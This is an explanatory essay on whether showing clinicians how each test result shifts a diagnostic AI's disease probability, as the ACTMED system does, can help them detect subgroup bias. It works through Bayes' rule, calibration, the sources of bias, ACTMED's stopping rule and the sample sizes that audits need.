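# Can showing clinicians how each test result changes an AI's disease probabilities help them detect subgroup bias?

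## How test results change a disease probability, and what subgroup bias is

Diagnostic decision-support systems estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease from the patient's history, symptoms and test results. Many give only a final probability, but some update it after each test result, so that clinicians can see how much each result changed it. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents one such system, ACTMED. The paper suggests, but does not test, that ACTMED would help clinicians "identify and assess such biases in real time", where "such biases" means errors that fall on under-represented groups of patients. Judging this suggestion requires understanding how a test result should change a probability, and what it means for a model to be wrong about a group of patients rather than one patient.

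### One patient, one test

If a patient has a 20% probability of disease before a test, that 20% is the prior, or pre-test, probability. It starts from how common the disease is. *Likelihood ratios*, a primer for clinicians, uses glaucoma as its example. About 2.5% of south Indians over 40 have the common form, so anyone of that age at a general eye clinic there starts with a 2.5% probability. History and examination then raise or lower that probability.

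Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90% (it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it is negative in 90% of people who do not). In a group of 1,000 patients like this one, 180 of the 200 with the disease test positive, and so do 80 of the 800 without it. So 180 of the 260 patients who test positive, or 69%, have the disease. Of the 740 who test negative, 20 have it, or just under 3%. These percentages are the posterior, or post-test, probabilities of disease. A positive result still leaves a 31% chance that the patient does not have the disease, because people without it outnumber people with it four to one before testing.

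The same sum is shorter in odds. The odds of disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, so 20% becomes 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive result here it is 0.90/0.10 = 9, and for a negative result 0.10/0.90, about 0.11. Bayes' rule then reads:

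posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A positive result multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 9, which gives 2.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

A likelihood ratio of 9 is good. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide in which values above 10 indicate a large increase in the likelihood of disease, 5 to 10 a moderate increase, and 2 to 5 a small one. Many tests in use or under study have ratios at the lower end of this range. *Bayes at the Bedside* (Zettl and Hecker, 2026) describes a patient with multiple sclerosis and a suspected relapse who has a blood test for neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve fibres release. The test has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 70%, which give a likelihood ratio of 2.7, so a raised level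 increases the probability of active inflammation from 30% to about 54%.

How far the probability moves also depends on where it began. A likelihood ratio of 9 takes a patient from 1% to 8%, from 20% to 69%, or from 90% to 99%. The evidence is equally strong each time, yet the belief shift (the change from prior to posterior) is 7, 49 and 9 percentage points. Taking logarithms separates the two:

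log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, a positive result on the test above adds 2.20 to the log-odds and a negative one subtracts 2.20, whatever the prior. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses this quantity to explain model predictions. They argue that people, including experts, tend to neglect base rates, and that a posterior shown alone mixes the base rate with the evidence. Their method therefore displays the prior log-odds, a weight for each group of inputs, and the total.

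### Three tests in a row

When a second test follows, the posterior from the first becomes the new prior. Here is the same patient over three invented tests:

| Result | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A positive | 20% | 9 | +2.20 | 69% |
| Test B negative | 69% | 0.5 | −0.69 | 53% |
| Test C positive | 53% | 4 | +1.39 | 82% |

The weights add up to 2.89. Added to the starting log-odds of −1.39, they give 1.50, which converts back to 82%.

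A belief display is any screen or text that shows the user some version of this table, such as a row of percentages (20, 69, 53, 82), a line graph of them, or a list with A and C under "for" and B under "against". Few displays would show all five columns, but a clinician who sees the percentages can calculate the rest. Dividing the odds after a result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that the model has in effect applied. This works even for a system that never calculates likelihood ratios, such as ACTMED, in which a language model produces a new probability after each result.

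Multiplying likelihood ratios from a textbook can give the wrong probability. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain that the weights add up correctly only if each is conditional on the evidence before it. If a clinician runs test A twice on the same blood sample, the second positive adds almost no information, since whatever produced the first probably produced the second. Multiplying by 9 both times would give 95%, which is too high.

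A test's likelihood ratio also depends on which patients are tested. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes that likelihood ratios vary with the testing setting, earlier tests, and the patient's sex and age. The clinicians' primer describes the ratio's components as immune to prevalence, which is arithmetically true because sensitivity is calculated only from sick people and specificity only from healthy ones, but both can still change with which sick and healthy people are included. The sensitivity of the neurofilament test can vary widely. Zettl and Hecker use 81% in their example, but they also cite a study in which 46 of 65 patients with visibly active lesions on MRI had no level above the 95th percentile, so the test caught fewer than a third of them at that cut-off.

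### Calibration and subgroup bias

One patient's diagnosis rarely shows that a probability was wrong, because the less likely outcome can follow even a reasonable estimate. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) define moderate calibration to mean, for example, that 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the disease. A weaker requirement is that the average prediction match the overall rate of disease. A much stronger one, which they consider utopian, is that predictions be right for every combination of patient characteristics.

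Subgroup bias lies in the gap between the moderate standard and the utopian one. It is systematic error in an identifiable group of patients that is larger than, or different from, the model's error in others. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, measure it for calibration as

δ(z) = average of (outcome − predicted risk) among patients in group z

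where the outcome is 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who does not. A positive δ means that the model underestimates risk in the group, a negative δ that it overestimates.

An example from Hoessly (2026), *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that an overall figure can completely hide subgroup bias. A model gives each of 100 patients a risk of either 80% or 20%. The 80% group consists of 40 women whose true risk is 90% and 10 men whose true risk is 40%. The 20% group consists of 40 men whose true risk is 10% and 10 women whose true risk is 60%. The average true risk in each group equals the predicted risk, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its prediction is wrong for every patient. Neher and Wolfson's formula gives a δ of +0.16 for the women and −0.16 for the men, and the two cancel.

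Calibration is only one measure of subgroup bias. A model may also miss more cases or raise more false alarms in one group. Neher and Wolfson point out that the common fairness criteria generally cannot all be met at once. They also distinguish a difference in performance from unfairness, which depends on how clinicians use the model and who bears the consequences.

The groups affected by bias may not be ones a clinician would think of. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for badly served patients without predefined categories, and some of the groups it found were defined more by circumstances than by demography, such as patients whose images were taken from the side. In one group, marked by support devices and the need for an interpreter, the model was right 89% of the time but detected only 37% of the positive cases, which can happen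 when most patients are healthy.

### How the bias gets in

The most familiar route to subgroup bias is under-representation in the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray models on image sets with different proportions of men and women, while keeping the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes. Models performed worse on the sex under-represented in training, and the drop was already significant at a split of 25 to 75. Balancing the data did not measurably reduce performance on the majority sex.

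Evidence from routine hospital data is less clear. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), F1 scores were worst for patients under 40 in all three datasets examined, where they made up between 6% and 32% of patients. The paper attributes this to the small number of patients in that age group. But F1 also tends to fall where disease is rarer, as it usually is in younger people, so under-representation may explain only part of the gap.

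A model can also learn doctors' mistakes, because the training labels that state who was ill usually come from clinical records. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models trained on such labels wrongly classified patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. In the only one of the three X-ray collections that recorded ethnicity and insurance, the groups with more missed disease included Black and Hispanic patients, women, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. These groups also had fewer false alarms, which suggests that the models consistently erred towards "healthy" rather than at random. In another collection, men had more missed disease than women. Doctors already under-diagnose some of these groups, so the labels may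 contain a bias that the model repeats or magnifies.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which models were trained on data that relabelled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy, then tested against the correct labels. Performance on that group fell more when a model could easily tell the groups apart. When it could not, performance mostly recovered, because the model applied to everyone what it had learned from the correctly labelled patients. Checking a model against the same faulty records would count a repeated under-diagnosis as a correct answer.

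Bias can also come from tests that work differently in different bodies. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics. Age and body mass index also strongly affect neurofilament levels. Even with plentiful training data and correct diagnoses, a model that uses one likelihood ratio for everybody will change the disease probability too much for some patients and too little for others. These sources of bias also compound one another. If the training data include few patients with darker skin, a model has little chance of learning to interpret their oximeter readings differently.

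### Three tasks inside "detecting bias"

"Detecting bias in real time" runs together three things that a clinician would have to do.

To notice that a model is wrong about a particular patient, a clinician needs an independent idea of what the probability should be, or of how far a given result should move it, and must be willing to act on that idea. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes this harder. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists four ways reliance on AI may harm diagnosis: automation bias, loss of unassisted skill, undetected model failure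 and demographic disparity.

To recognise that the error belongs to a group, a clinician has to compare many patients whose true diagnosis is known. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. In a group where 20% have the disease, reaching 200 cases takes about 1,000 patients. A gap as large as the one in Hoessly's example would show up sooner, but only over several dozen patients of the same sex, and only if somebody kept count. *One Size Fits None* (2025) proposes reporting a model's results by subgroup so that clinicians can tell when to question its output. They would then not have to infer the group's error from their own patients.

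The last step is correction, which can also be done for one patient or for a whole group. A doctor can override one patient's probability, but doing this well requires knowing the direction of the error and roughly its size. Correcting the model for the group requires re-estimating it or changing its thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that separate thresholds are hard to set for small groups, where the estimates are very uncertain.

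Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A doctor who rejects a bad recommendation for one elderly woman has noticed an error, but may think it was an isolated case. A hospital statistician can establish that a model fails elderly women without seeing a belief display. It is therefore sensible to judge evidence on ACTMED's claim by which of these tasks it tests.

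## The ACTMED system and its untested claim about bias

ACTMED is mainly a tool for choosing tests. After each result, it recommends the next test. It produces disease probabilities as a by-product of that choice, and a clinician might notice bias in them. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues presented ACTMED in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

### How ACTMED chooses a test

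Suppose a doctor suspects chronic kidney disease. ACTMED puts the patient's age, symptoms and existing results into a short written description and sends it to a language model, which returns a single probability of disease, called the prior. For each test still available, the model generates ten plausible results for this patient and estimates what the probability would be after each one. The system recommends the test that would change the probability most on average. The doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation and enters the actual result, and the cycle repeats.

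ACTMED measures the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prior p and a posterior q it is

KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a result would raise the probability from 10% to 60%, this gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 1.075 − 0.324, or about 0.75 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A result that leaves the probability at 10% scores zero. ACTMED averages the scores of the ten simulated results. If one of them led to 60% and the other nine to about 4%, the test would score a little under 0.1. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has p and q the other way round, which would make the first figure 0.55.)

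KL divergence rewards a large change in probability in either direction. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues use the move from 10% to 60% to explain why they did not use the more obvious rule of choosing the test that most reduces uncertainty. A doctor is less certain at 60% than at 10%, so that rule would penalize an informative result and might prefer a useless test that leaves a confident mistake uncorrected.

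The paper illustrates the procedure with one patient who may have hepatitis C. These are the expected divergences for six of the ten blood tests on offer:

| Test | At the start | After AST | After AST and ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.316 | done | done |
| Bilirubin | 0.191 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| ALT | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| GGT | 0.138 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Total protein | 0.126 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
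| ALP | 0.041 | 0.028 | done |

AST, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, has the highest score, so ACTMED recommends it first. Once the AST result is in, the score for ALT falls from 0.172 to 0.014. This makes medical sense, because ALT is an enzyme from the same cells and would mostly repeat the AST result. ALP, which had the lowest score of the ten tests at the start, now has the highest of those remaining, though all of their scores are low.

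### When testing stops

ACTMED stops testing when no remaining test is likely to change the probability of disease much. It measures the change a test is expected to make as a divergence, in nats, and compares this with a threshold. The threshold is the divergence of a move part of the way from the current probability to 50%, which ACTMED treats as the line between "ill" and "not ill". A setting called γ determines how far along the way. With γ at 0.5 and a current probability of 20%, the move is to 35%, so a test needs an expected divergence of at least 0.06 nats.

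The bar gets higher as the probability approaches zero. At 5%, with the same γ, the target is 27.5% and the bar is 0.27 nats, more than four times as high. This could matter for a group whose probability of disease the model underestimates. If the model's starting probability for such a patient is far too low, the system will recommend a test only when that same model predicts a much larger shift. The patient may then get no further tests, so the clinician would have no further belief shifts to question.

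Even without such an error, the system may order few tests. At the strictest setting in the paper (γ = 0.7), GPT-4o, the stronger of the two OpenAI models used, ordered an average of 1.0 test per kidney patient, 1.7 per diabetes patient and 2.3 per hepatitis patient.

### Where the probabilities come from

In the earlier worked example, the test's known accuracy determined the posterior. ACTMED stores no sensitivities or specificities, and instead computes its belief shift as the difference between two separate answers from the language model. The model is instructed to return only a number, closer to 1 when the laboratory values suggest disease and closer to 0 when they are normal. The clinician can therefore see how far the probability moved, but is given no reason for the change.

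The method doesn't require the two answers to be consistent with each other. In an invented kidney example in the appendix, the prior is 20%. A high creatinine (a waste product that failing kidneys clear poorly) raises it to 65%, and a normal creatinine raises it to 22%. Under Bayes' rule, this is impossible unless some third result lowers it, because the posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, must average out to the prior. The example may be just a slip in the paper, but the method wouldn't prevent a language model from making the same mistake.

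The comparison of selection rules is another sign that ACTMED's probabilities may not follow Bayes' rule. If they did, expected KL divergence and expected reduction in uncertainty would be equal, so both rules should choose the same tests, but in ACTMED they chose different ones. With GPT-4o on the hepatitis data, the KL rule gave 84% accuracy and the uncertainty rule 77%. The small sample of ten simulated results may explain some of the gap, but probabilities that break Bayes' rule would also produce it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) examines this more directly by comparing language models' probabilities with a Bayesian calculation from the same evidence.

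*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces step-by-step diagnostic programs back to the 1960s and explains that few came into wide use because somebody had to collect expert probabilities linking each finding to each disease. ACTMED avoids this work by taking the probabilities from a language model, but this leaves no list of likelihoods to check against published test accuracy.

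### The claim about bias

In their paragraph on limitations, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues concede that bias remains a concern, "particularly for under-represented patient subgroups". They respond in one sentence that ACTMED shows how test results influence the probability of disease, so clinicians can spot such biases "in real time" and act to correct them.

That single answer covers noticing an error, tracing it to a group and correcting it. The paper cites no study in support, and its experiments address two other hypotheses: that language models can simulate realistic test results, and that choosing tests in this way makes diagnosis more accurate and efficient. The van der Schaar Lab (2025), which developed ACTMED, argues in its summary of the work that clinicians' review of the intermediate results ensures transparency, but does not mention bias.

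### The patients and the results

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues ran ACTMED on three public datasets and a set of simulated cases. These are the results for GPT-4o, when ACTMED could choose three tests and when the model simply had all of them:

| Dataset | Patients | Accuracy, three chosen tests | Accuracy, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 157 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Hepatitis C | 112 | 83.9% | 80.7% |
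| Diabetes | 768 | 66.8% | 59.2% |
| Simulated cases | about 110 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

The kidney set consists of the patients whose records had no missing values. The hepatitis set has 56 infected patients and 56 healthy people. All 768 people in the diabetes set are women aged 21 or over with Pima (Native American) heritage. Each simulated case has an artificial healthy counterpart, created by changing the case's laboratory values.

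The paper breaks its results down by dataset, model and true diagnosis, but not by sex, age or ethnicity. The hepatitis data include age and sex, so a breakdown by either was possible, but the groups would have been too small for firm conclusions. The data include only 56 infected patients in total, and Van Calster and colleagues cite 200 as a minimum for a precise calibration curve.

The diabetes data come closest to a result about a group. The precision and recall in the paper imply that about 35% of the women had diabetes. GPT-4o gave those with diabetes an average risk of 80% and those without it an average of 55%. Its average across all the women was about 64%, nearly 30 percentage points too high. Its accuracy of 66.8% is barely better than the 65% it would have achieved by predicting that none of the women had diabetes. With GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, the average risk rose from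 61% after one test to 77% after all of them. If the model had updated its probabilities correctly, the increases and decreases would have roughly cancelled out and the average would have stayed about the same.

The large overestimate in a Native American group may reflect subgroup bias, but these data cannot establish that. They include no men and no women of other backgrounds, so we cannot tell whether the model would have overestimated their risk just as much. The prompt also told the model that the patients were Pima women. The paper does not report a run without that sentence, which would have shown whether their heritage had raised the estimates.

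It is also doubtful that a clinician would have noticed the error, since 55% might be right for any one of these women. The error only becomes obvious in the average over several hundred women.

### What the clinicians judged

Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students each reviewed the same 90 ACTMED decisions, which came from ten simulated patients per dataset with three tests each. In 94.5% of the 450 ratings, they judged the choice of test and the resulting change in risk to be clinically reasonable. The reviewers also said that they would be reluctant to trust a black-box model, and that seeing the steps gave them confidence in the system.

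These ratings are decent evidence that ACTMED's behaviour looks sensible to doctors, but they don't show that doctors can find its mistakes. To measure that, a study has to include steps known to be wrong, then count how many of them the reviewers flag and how many correct steps they flag by mistake. A reviewer who approved every step would give ACTMED a perfect score for reasonableness but detect no mistakes. About 25 of the 450 ratings were unfavourable, and the paper does not report whether the model was wrong in those cases.

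The accuracy figures suggest that the reviewers may have approved some steps that led to wrong answers. If the 30 simulated patients were typical of the datasets, ACTMED would have misdiagnosed about five of them. That alone would not make the reviewers careless, because a series of reasonable steps can lead to a wrong diagnosis, even for good doctors. This probably happened in the diabetes data. The reviewers rated the choice of test and the change in risk, but not the starting probability (the prior). If a model starts a woman at 50% when 20% would be right, and then adjusts sensibly for each result, every change can be reasonable while the probability remains far too high.

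The review also could not test for subgroup bias. To do that, the reviewers would have needed to see comparable patients from different groups, with the model wrong about only one group.

### The case for the claim

There is still a good argument that a belief display should help. A clinician who sees a prior and three belief shifts has four things to disagree with instead of a single verdict, and a specialist knows about some of them.

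Suppose a model gives a woman a 30% probability of hepatitis C. A liver specialist may feel that this is too low, but a vague feeling is easy to dismiss. If the display shows that a clearly raised AST increased her probability only from 20% to 30%, the specialist can see that the model multiplied the odds by just 1.7. A specialist who thinks the result should have multiplied them by 4 then has a specific objection, and can use the display to correct the estimate, since a starting probability of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 4 give 50%.

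Two features of ACTMED strengthen this argument. First, it shows how each simulated result would change the probability before anyone does the test, so a clinician can object before the real result arrives and makes the model's answer look natural. Second, its probabilities determine which test it recommends. By contrast, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite evidence that language models' verbal explanations often fail to reflect how the model reached its answer.

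Moving from one patient to a group is harder, but ACTMED may offer a way to try, because clinicians can change the information and query the system again. A doctor who suspected a problem with a woman's result could enter the same results for a man and compare the two shifts in probability. A difference would show that the patient's sex affected the model's answer, and the doctor would not have to wait for hundreds of confirmed diagnoses to see it. It would not show that the answer was wrong, because some results do mean different things in men and women. The check would also miss a model that ignored such a difference. The ACTMED paper does not propose this use, and it would help only doctors who already suspected a problem and had time to investigate.

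### Other systems that diagnose step by step

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, later compared ACTMED's accuracy with that of CaRDI, their system that takes into account how serious a missed disease would be. In 490 test cases, CaRDI ranked the right disease first about 96% of the time and ACTMED about 85%. CaRDI needed fewer than four questions per patient, while ACTMED needed more than six.

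CaRDI updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using likelihoods counted from training cases, so it cannot produce a contradiction like the one in the creatinine example. But it uses one likelihood for each pair of finding and disease, whatever the patient's age or sex. If a symptom were weaker evidence in women, CaRDI would still give it the same weight in both sexes, and its belief shifts would look consistent. Zhou and colleagues write that clinical use would require "evaluation of diagnostic errors across patient groups", which amounts to a subgroup audit.

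Several other systems from 2026 produce output that a belief display could show. *EviDx* (2026) describes one that reports a full set of disease probabilities at every step. A prompt in *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation* (2026) has the model support each new probability with up to 600 characters of text, which would give clinicians the reasons that ACTMED leaves out. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MedAction* that language models often keep their first diagnosis despite contrary evidence, or switch between unrelated diagnoses. Such crude errors should be fairly easy to see on a display, whether or not they are related to the patient's group.

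Microsoft's MAI-DxO, probably the best-known system of this kind, uses the probabilities internally. One language model simulates a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding, while "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult published cases, where it reached about 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model. The 21 physicians in the comparison averaged 20% on a subset of the cases, but they worked alone, without search engines, and saw none of the panel's output. The study therefore did not test how doctors would interpret the system's probabilities.

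Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, with a score of 83%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that this study was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes, and that a hospital study is planned. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the original benchmark included no patients who were healthy or had harmless conditions, so it could not measure how often the system finds disease in people who do not have it. GPT-4o made this error with the Pima women, and a study in ordinary practice could measure how often the system makes it.

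## What a change in probability can and cannot reveal

A diagnostic model can go wrong in its starting probability, the weight it gives a test result, the data it receives, or its choice of tests. The source of an error affects how much of it a clinician can see on a belief display. The examples below assume a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly, which is the easiest case for the clinician because every number on the screen has a definite meaning.

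### A wrong starting point

Suppose that 30% of the patients in some group have the disease by the time a doctor suspects it, but the model starts them at 10%. The three invented tests from the earlier example then give these probabilities:

| Stage | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% |
| Test A positive (likelihood ratio 9) | 50% | 79% |
| Test B negative (0.5) | 33% | 66% |
| Test C positive (4) | 67% | 89% |

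Every step in the model's column is correct. Test A, for example, multiplies the odds by 9 in both columns, which adds 2.20 to the log-odds. But the model's log-odds start 1.35 too low, and they stay 1.35 too low after each result because correct updates don't remove the initial error.

A clinician who checks only the belief shifts would therefore see no problem. ACTMED also shows the starting probability, and a clinician who knew that 30% was right could reject the 10% before ordering any test. Correcting it would also be easy, because the model's likelihood ratios are still usable. But the clinician has to know how common the disease is among patients of this group who come to this clinic with these symptoms, and a textbook prevalence doesn't provide that. Prior probabilities also seem to be hard to understand. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners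 who used their weight-of-evidence display, and some struggled with the prior even though the display showed it separately.

Bias related to age or sex is especially likely to enter through the first probability, or prior. In the kidney and hepatitis experiments, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave ACTMED the patient's age and sex before asking for this probability. In the diabetes experiment, it had the patient's age and the fact that she was a Pima woman. The prior already includes any effect of these details, so no belief shift shows it.

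A small change to the display would help clinicians see how a patient's sex affects the probability. The system could run the model without the patient's sex, then add it and run the model again. If the probability fell from 30% to 10% for a female patient, the clinician would see that her sex had lowered the model's odds of disease as much as a test result with a likelihood ratio of 0.26, and could question whether it deserved that much weight.

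### A wrong weight for the test result

Now suppose the model starts from the correct probability of disease, 20%, and uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but in one group the sensitivity is only 60%. Of 1,000 patients in that group, 200 have the disease. The test is negative for 80 of them and for 720 of the 800 healthy patients. The probability of disease after a negative result is therefore 80 in 800, or 10%. A model that assumes 90% sensitivity for everybody shows just under 3%.

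After a positive result, the model shows a probability of 69% when the correct figure is 60%, but either would probably lead to more tests. The error matters more after a negative result, because the doctor may send home a patient whose risk is more than three times what the model shows.

A drop from 20% to 3% matches the test's published accuracy, so only a clinician who knows the test's sensitivity in this group can tell that it is too large. A clinician who knows only the published figure will agree with the wrong model, and might conclude that a better model, which stopped at 10%, gave a good test too little weight.

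Blood tests for natriuretic peptides, which the heart releases under strain, are a documented example. Doctors treat a low level as evidence against heart failure, but people with obesity tend to have lower levels, so the test misses more cases among them. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning to optimize use of natriuretic peptides*, pooled individual records of 8,493 patients with suspected acute heart failure. At the recommended threshold, one of these tests, BNP, detected 96.0% of cases overall but only 88.9% in obese patients. If specificity in obese patients matches the overall 56.5%, a negative result lowers an obese patient's probability of heart failure from 20% to about 4.7%, but a model using the overall figures would show 1.7%.

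By contrast, in the same records, BNP was about as sensitive in patients with previous heart failure as in everyone else, at 96.4%. Yet 23% of those with a level below the threshold had acute heart failure, compared with 6% of all patients below it. Much of the difference arises because their probability of acute heart failure was already 75% before the test. A clinician who saw only that the model missed too many cases in both groups could not tell that one group needed a different weight for the test result and the other mainly a different prior.

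The gap can be wider for NT-proBNP, a related test. I.M. Matters' *NT-proBNP thresholds insufficient to diagnose HF in ambulatory patients with chronic dyspnea* (2025) summarises a study of outpatients with long-standing breathlessness, some of whom had heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. The usual threshold detected 82% of cases in patients with a body mass index under 35, but 67% in those at 35 or above.

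But obesity does not weaken the test everywhere. *Age‐adjusted natriuretic peptide thresholds for a diagnosis of heart failure*, a study of patients in the community, found that NT-proBNP performed similarly across obesity classes. Age made more difference. At the usual threshold, the test missed 16% of cases in men under 50, compared with 6% in men overall. A doctor who knows that obesity lowers the test's sensitivity may not know by how much in a particular clinic.

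Natriuretic peptides are a favourable case for the claim about ACTMED because specialists have published how results differ in obese patients. *A Novel N-Terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide Assay* lists lower thresholds that experts recommend for these patients, so a cardiologist could well object to a model that ignored body mass index. For many other tests and groups, nobody has measured whether accuracy differs.

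Doudesis and colleagues built the correction into a model called CoDE-HF. It combines the peptide level with body mass index, age, kidney function and other patient data, so the same level can affect the result differently in different patients. The model performed consistently across subgroups. Building it required data from several thousand patients with confirmed diagnoses.

### Faulty measurements and faulty records

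Sometimes the model interprets a result correctly, but the result itself is wrong. Suppose a device turns a third of abnormal readings into normal ones in one group, much as pulse oximeters can miss low oxygen in patients with darker skin. Suppose also that 200 of every 1,000 patients in the group have the disease, and that the test has 90% sensitivity and specificity when the device is accurate. An accurate device would detect 180 of the sick patients, but the faulty one detects only 120. The other 80 have normal readings, as do 747 healthy patients, so nearly 10% of patients with a normal reading have the disease. The display shows 3%, which would be right for an accurate device.

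These figures are almost the same as those for the wrong weight, but knowing the test's published accuracy no longer helps, because the model has applied it correctly. A clinician may doubt the reading because the patient looks ill, but the fall from 20% to 3% on the screen gives no reason to doubt it.

Errors in medical records are even harder to see, because they can mislead the model and the people checking it in the same way. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) describes how this happens. Developers often treat untested patients as disease-free, and doctors test some groups less than others at the same level of risk. Suppose that 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors give a perfect test to 90% of one group and 50% of the other, chosen at random within each group. The records would then show the disease in 18% of the first group and 10%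 of the second.

A model trained on these records will start patients in the less-tested group at about 10%, half the correct figure. A clinician who looks up the hospital's data will also find 10%. A subgroup audit that uses the same records will compare an average prediction of 10% with a recorded rate of 10% and find no error. To find the error, somebody would have to test a sample of the patients whom doctors had left untested.

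### A test that the system never suggests

Because of ACTMED's stopping rule, a starting probability that is too low can also prevent the next test.

Take the group that starts at 10% when 30% is right, and suppose that the only remaining test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. With γ at 0.5, the middle setting in the ACTMED paper, these are the figures in nats:

| Starting probability | Change required | Change expected from the test | Decision |
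|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the model's) | 0.154 | 0.146 | Stop |
| 30% (correct) | 0.023 | 0.316 | Test |

The test's value is almost fourteen times the threshold for ordering it when the AI starts from the correct probability, but just below the threshold when it starts from the wrong one. In that second case the test is not ordered, and the AI's final disease probability is 10%. Of every 1,000 such patients, 300 have the disease, and the test would have been positive in 270 of them.

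The figures assume that the model simulates test results with the right accuracy and frequency for its own prior, which a language model may not do. The margin is also narrow, since a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity would offer 0.21 nats and ACTMED would recommend it. So a low prior will not always stop the testing. When it does, clinicians might still see that a simulated result would raise the probability from 10% to 50% and order the test anyway, but they would have to look for this after the system had reported that no further test was worthwhile.

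### How many patients it takes

Suppose a doctor suspects that the model is using the wrong weight described above. The model gives patients in one group a 3% probability of disease after a negative test, and the doctor wonders whether the true figure is 10%. Then one of these patients turns out to have the disease.

Bayes' rule also applies to the suspicion that the model is wrong. A missed case is 3.7 times as likely at a true rate of 10% as at the model's unrounded figure of 2.7%. After one missed case, a doctor who had put the chance that the model was wrong in this way at 5% should raise it to 16%. That is a reason to look further, but it is far from proof. If the doctor saw ten patients and the other nine were healthy, the factor falls from 3.7 to 1.8.

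A formal test needs many more patients. If the doctor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10% against a stated 3%, an exact binomial calculation gives 66 patients, with five or more cases as the signal. On average, about two of the 66 would have the disease if the model is right, compared with between six and seven if the true rate is 10%. The usual normal approximation gives 58 patients, or 51 with the unrounded 2.7%, but it is poor for such rare events.

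All 66 patients must belong to the group, test negative, and later receive a reliable diagnosis. Since 80% of the group test negative, the doctor has to test about 83 of its members. At one a week, this takes more than a year and a half. For the smaller gap with BNP in obesity, the doctor would need roughly 180 test-negative patients by the same approximation.

Even then, the doctor would have shown only that the model is wrong about this group, and it might be equally wrong about everyone. Subgroup bias is a difference between groups. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of patients needed to show such a difference. For rates of 3% and 10%, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the formula gives about 190 test-negative patients in each group. Singh and colleagues point out that equal groups are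 not the most efficient choice. Taking more patients from the group whose results vary more would reduce the total from about 380 to 355, with 226 from the group with the higher rate.

Small samples can also make a good model look bad. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients given a risk of 0 to 5%, the estimated outcome rate ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. A clinician judging a model from memory has the same problem, usually with fewer patients.

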